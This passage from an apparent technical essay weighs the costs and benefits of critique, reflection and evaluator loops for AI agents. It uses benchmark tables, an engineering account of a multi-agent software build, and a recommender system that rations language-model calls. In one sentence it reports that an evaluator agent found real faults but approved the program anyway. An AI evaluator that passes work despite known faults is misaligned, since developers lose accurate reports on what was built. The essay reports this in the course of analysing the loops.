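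Deleting old critiques can cost more than it saves. The caching discount covers only the opening stretch of the prompt that matches the previous one, so if an early turn changes, the provider charges full price for everything after it, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) describes. Suppose the system in the example deletes a 500-token critique from turn 2 when it reaches turn 10. Over the rest of a twenty-turn run, this saves the equivalent of 550 fresh tokens. But the provider charges full price once for about 7,000 tokens of later history, which adds the equivalent of 6,300 fresh tokens. For the same reason, a separate critic whose prompt opens with different instructions can't share the agent's cache.

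### Giving the baseline the same budget

Extra attempts can raise accuracy without criticism, so a loop that beats a single answer may have gained only from using more computation. A fair test gives the simpler method the same amount of computation.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made this point in *AI Agents That Matter* by rerunning well-known coding agents and comparing them with plain retries. The retry methods ran each program on the example tests that came with the problem and, if the program failed, asked GPT-4 again, up to five attempts in all. The table gives averages over five runs of the 164 HumanEval problems.

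| System | Correct (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 (searches through alternative programs) | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| LDB with GPT-4 (debugs the program step by step) | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Retry with more randomness in later attempts | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Start with a cheap model, move to dearer ones after a failure | 85.0 | $0.27 |

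The best elaborate agent was no more accurate than retrying with added randomness, and it cost 2.6 times as much. Retrying is itself a correction loop with external feedback, so this is evidence against written reflections and elaborate searches, but not against tests. The models had also improved since Shinn and colleagues' original experiment, where GPT-4 alone scored 80.1% and so left Reflexion more errors to correct. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that elaborate agents might still help on harder programming tasks.

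*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) ran a stricter comparison on maths questions with no outside feedback. It compared each method with a majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. The vote used as many tokens as the method generated, including its critiques. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models, on 150 GSM8K questions and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

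| Correct answers (%) | GSM8K | Vote at the same cost | MATH-500 | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 88.7 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 88.7 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Reflexion, three forced retries | 87.3 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
| Model picks the best of eight answers | 90.7 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

Self-Refine generated nearly five times as much text as answering once, with the same accuracy. The same thing happened in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The published version of Reflexion stops when the model judges its answer correct. The smallest model judged its answer correct on every question, so Mirzaei forced Reflexion to retry.

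In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse. The other 26 don't show that the methods match voting, because the experiment could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points. Counting only written tokens also favored methods that reread a lot of text. When Mirzaei counted input tokens as well for the method that picks among eight answers, it fell further behind voting, for example by 16.8 points instead of 14.1 with the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

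The study used small models, and majority voting works only when separate answers can match exactly, so it can't be used on eight different programs or customer conversations. The results are good evidence against using tokens to have a model recheck its maths answers without help, but they provide little evidence about critics that run tests or inspect a database.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its revision method used a much larger budget than the plain vote it was compared with. The method generates eight answers to each maths question, revises each over four rounds, and then takes a vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with this method and 29.4% with a plain vote over eight answers. Each round of revision had three steps, so the method made 104 calls per question, compared with 8 for the plain vote. Bilal and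 colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale the vote up to the same computation. Removing the critique step lowered the score only to 55.6%, so the written criticism accounts for little of the gain.

A developer can also spend the money on more reasoning by the agent itself. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of designing software specifications, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 out of 1 at its "high" setting, for $0.47 per task. That was 61% of the top score, which the same model reached at its maximum setting for about ten times the money. To be the better choice, a critic loop around the "high" setting would have to improve the score more than the maximum setting does for the same extra money.

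### What an evaluator added to a software build

*Harness design for long-running application development*, a 2026 engineering account from Anthropic, gives figures for much longer tasks. In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked in one sentence to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while a system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator took 6 hours and cost $200.

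The evaluator used the program in a browser as a person would and checked it against criteria it had agreed with the builder before each stage. It found, for instance, that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the start and end of a mouse drag. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's controls. The larger system's game was playable, although a wall blocked part of a level.

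Each system was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't isolate the evaluator's effect. The same $200 would have paid for about 22 single-agent runs, and the account has no data on whether the best of those would have worked.

A later build with Opus 4.6, this time of a music production program, gives the cost of each stage.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
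|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, while the two rounds of rebuilding that followed cost $42.77. A cheaper evaluator would therefore have saved little here, but one that raised false alarms could have wasted a lot of building time. The first evaluation correctly found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the second that the record button captured no sound.

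The evaluator also took human work to tune. In early runs, it found real faults but approved the program anyway, so the engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times. With Opus 4.6, the engineer ran the evaluator at the end of the build instead of at every stage, because the stronger model handled many parts reliably without it. Anthropic advises using an evaluator when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

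### Spending calls on users whose rankings can change

*Reflection Is Not Always Worth It* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual users of a recommender. Its system, BRAVE, works with an agent that combines $M$ ordinary recommenders. Each recommender scores the whole catalog, and the agent ranks the items for user $u$ by a sum of those scores, weighted differently for each user.

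During training, a language model judges each recommender's list for a user, then compares the lists, and the agent adjusts that user's weights. Xu and colleagues call this reflection, although it changes weights instead of producing a written lesson. All users also get an update that takes less compute and needs no language model.

New weights are useful only if they can change the ranking. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights move by at most $\rho$ in total, the gap between two items changes by at most $2\rho$. An item that leads by more than $2\rho$ therefore stays ahead whatever the language model outputs.

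BRAVE therefore looks for close rankings before it makes any calls. Its main signal is fragility,

$$g_{\text{frag}}(u) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_u^m,$$

where $\Delta_u^m$ is the gap between the top two items in recommender $m$'s list. Small gaps give a value close to zero, which means a fragile ranking. The other signal, $g_{\text{conf}}$, measures disagreement as one minus the average overlap between the recommenders' top lists. Disagreement is ambiguous, because one recommender may have found what the user wants or all of them may be wrong. A gate makes it count only when the ranking is already fragile:

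$$g(u) = g_{\text{frag}}(u) + 0.25\,g_{\text{conf}}(u)\cdot\mathbf{1}[g_{\text{frag}}(u)\ge q].$$

The last factor is a gate that equals 1 if the user's fragility reaches the median $q$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann's average gap is 0.10 and her disagreement is 0.2, while Ben's gap is 0.20 and his disagreement is 0.8. Without the gate, Ben would score 0.00 and rank ahead of Ann, who would score −0.05. If the median lies between them, the gate removes Ben's bonus and leaves him at −0.20, behind Ann.

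BRAVE then selects the share $B$ of users with the highest scores. Each selected user needs $M+1$ calls in every epoch (one pass through the training users). Every user also needs one call to write a profile and one to reorder the final list. For $n$ users and $t$ epochs, the total is

$$(M+1)Bnt + 2n.$$

The experiments used three recommenders and groups of 160 users. The reported savings match three epochs, in which case reflection for every user takes $4 \times 160 \times 3 + 320 = 2{,}240$ calls. A 60% budget takes 1,472 calls, which saves 34% instead of 40% because the budget doesn't reduce the last 320 calls. The table gives the results on Amazon purchases, over five groups of 160 users.

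| Users who get reflection | Calls per group | NDCG@20 | Users with the right item in the top 20, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by BRAVE | 704 | 0.0588 | 101 |
| 40%, chosen by BRAVE | 1,088 | 0.0625 | 106 |
| 60%, chosen by BRAVE | 1,472 | 0.0631 | 107 |
| 80%, chosen by BRAVE | 1,856 | 0.0630 | 106 |
| Everyone | 2,240 | 0.0612 | 104 |
| 60%, chosen at random | 1,472 | 0.0572 | 97 |

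The 60% budget gave the right item to only three more users in 800 than full reflection did, so it is safer to conclude only that BRAVE saved a third of the calls without a measurable loss. The gain was also three users on Yelp and ten on Goodreads, a collection of book ratings. The gate's contribution is harder to establish because fragility alone reached 105 users on Amazon.

A more direct test compared updates to each user's weights with and without the language model, from the same starting point. Users with high BRAVE scores gained the most, and those in the lowest fifth gained almost nothing or lost slightly. This supports the selection rule and suggests how full reflection could do worse than partial reflection.

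BRAVE reduces only the calls made during training. The shop still pays for a call each time it reorders a list, and Kapoor and colleagues showed that these repeated costs soon outweigh one-time costs in a heavily used system. VerRec instead trains the recommender on criticism, so daily use doesn't require a critic.

### Deciding what to check

The break-even failure rate can include the price of checking. Let $k$ be the average extra cost of the loop per task, including revisions, as a fraction of what one successful task is worth. The loop pays for itself when $p \cdot r - (1-p)\,d > k$, or

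$$p > \frac{d+k}{r+d}.$$

In Sun and colleagues' command-line tests, the agent failed 28% of its tasks, above the 12% failure rate at which the loop would break even if checking were free. If checking cost a tenth of the value of a success, the break-even rate would rise to about 26%, and the loop would barely be worth running. It could still be worth running on the harder tasks if the developer could identify them in advance.

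A developer can also save money by checking only the calls that change something, as in *Think Before You Act*, or by using a smaller critic. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with the small open model Phi-4-mini, NDCG@20 at the 60% budget fell only from 0.0631 to 0.0620. Kapoor and colleagues' scheme of starting with a cheap model saved even more, costing about a seventh as much as one GPT-4 attempt, but it was 4.6 points less accurate and needed tests to detect when the cheap model had failed.

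In *Think Once, Act Fast*, Lai, Li and Liu (2026) moved review into the background so that it doesn't delay the agent's actions. A fast model chooses each action, while a slower language model reviews low-confidence decisions and wrong predictions about what an action would do, then writes guidance for later tasks. The fast model took 0.08 to 0.58 seconds per decision on average, compared with 2.14 to 15.58 seconds for agents that used a large language model throughout.

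One fast model's success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms rose from 45.5% to 85.8% with guidance written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 82.8% when it chose every action itself. Reviews became rarer as guidance accumulated, falling from 22 in the first half of ALFWorld training to 3 in the second. But a background review arrives too late to stop the action that prompted it, so this design wouldn't protect the customer's ticket.

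The paper's most striking saving, on a crafting game, is weaker evidence. The combined system matched a GPT-6.1 Sol agent's perfect score for $0.36 instead of $5.38, but it used a different model, DeepSeek, for its reviews, and the fast model had already scored 100% on those tasks without help.

Limiting the number of rounds guards against the largest bills, because in late rounds the model reads the longest histories and usually fixes the least. The limit should depend on what the last check found. In the music program, stopping after the first evaluation would have saved about $50 but left users unable to move a clip.
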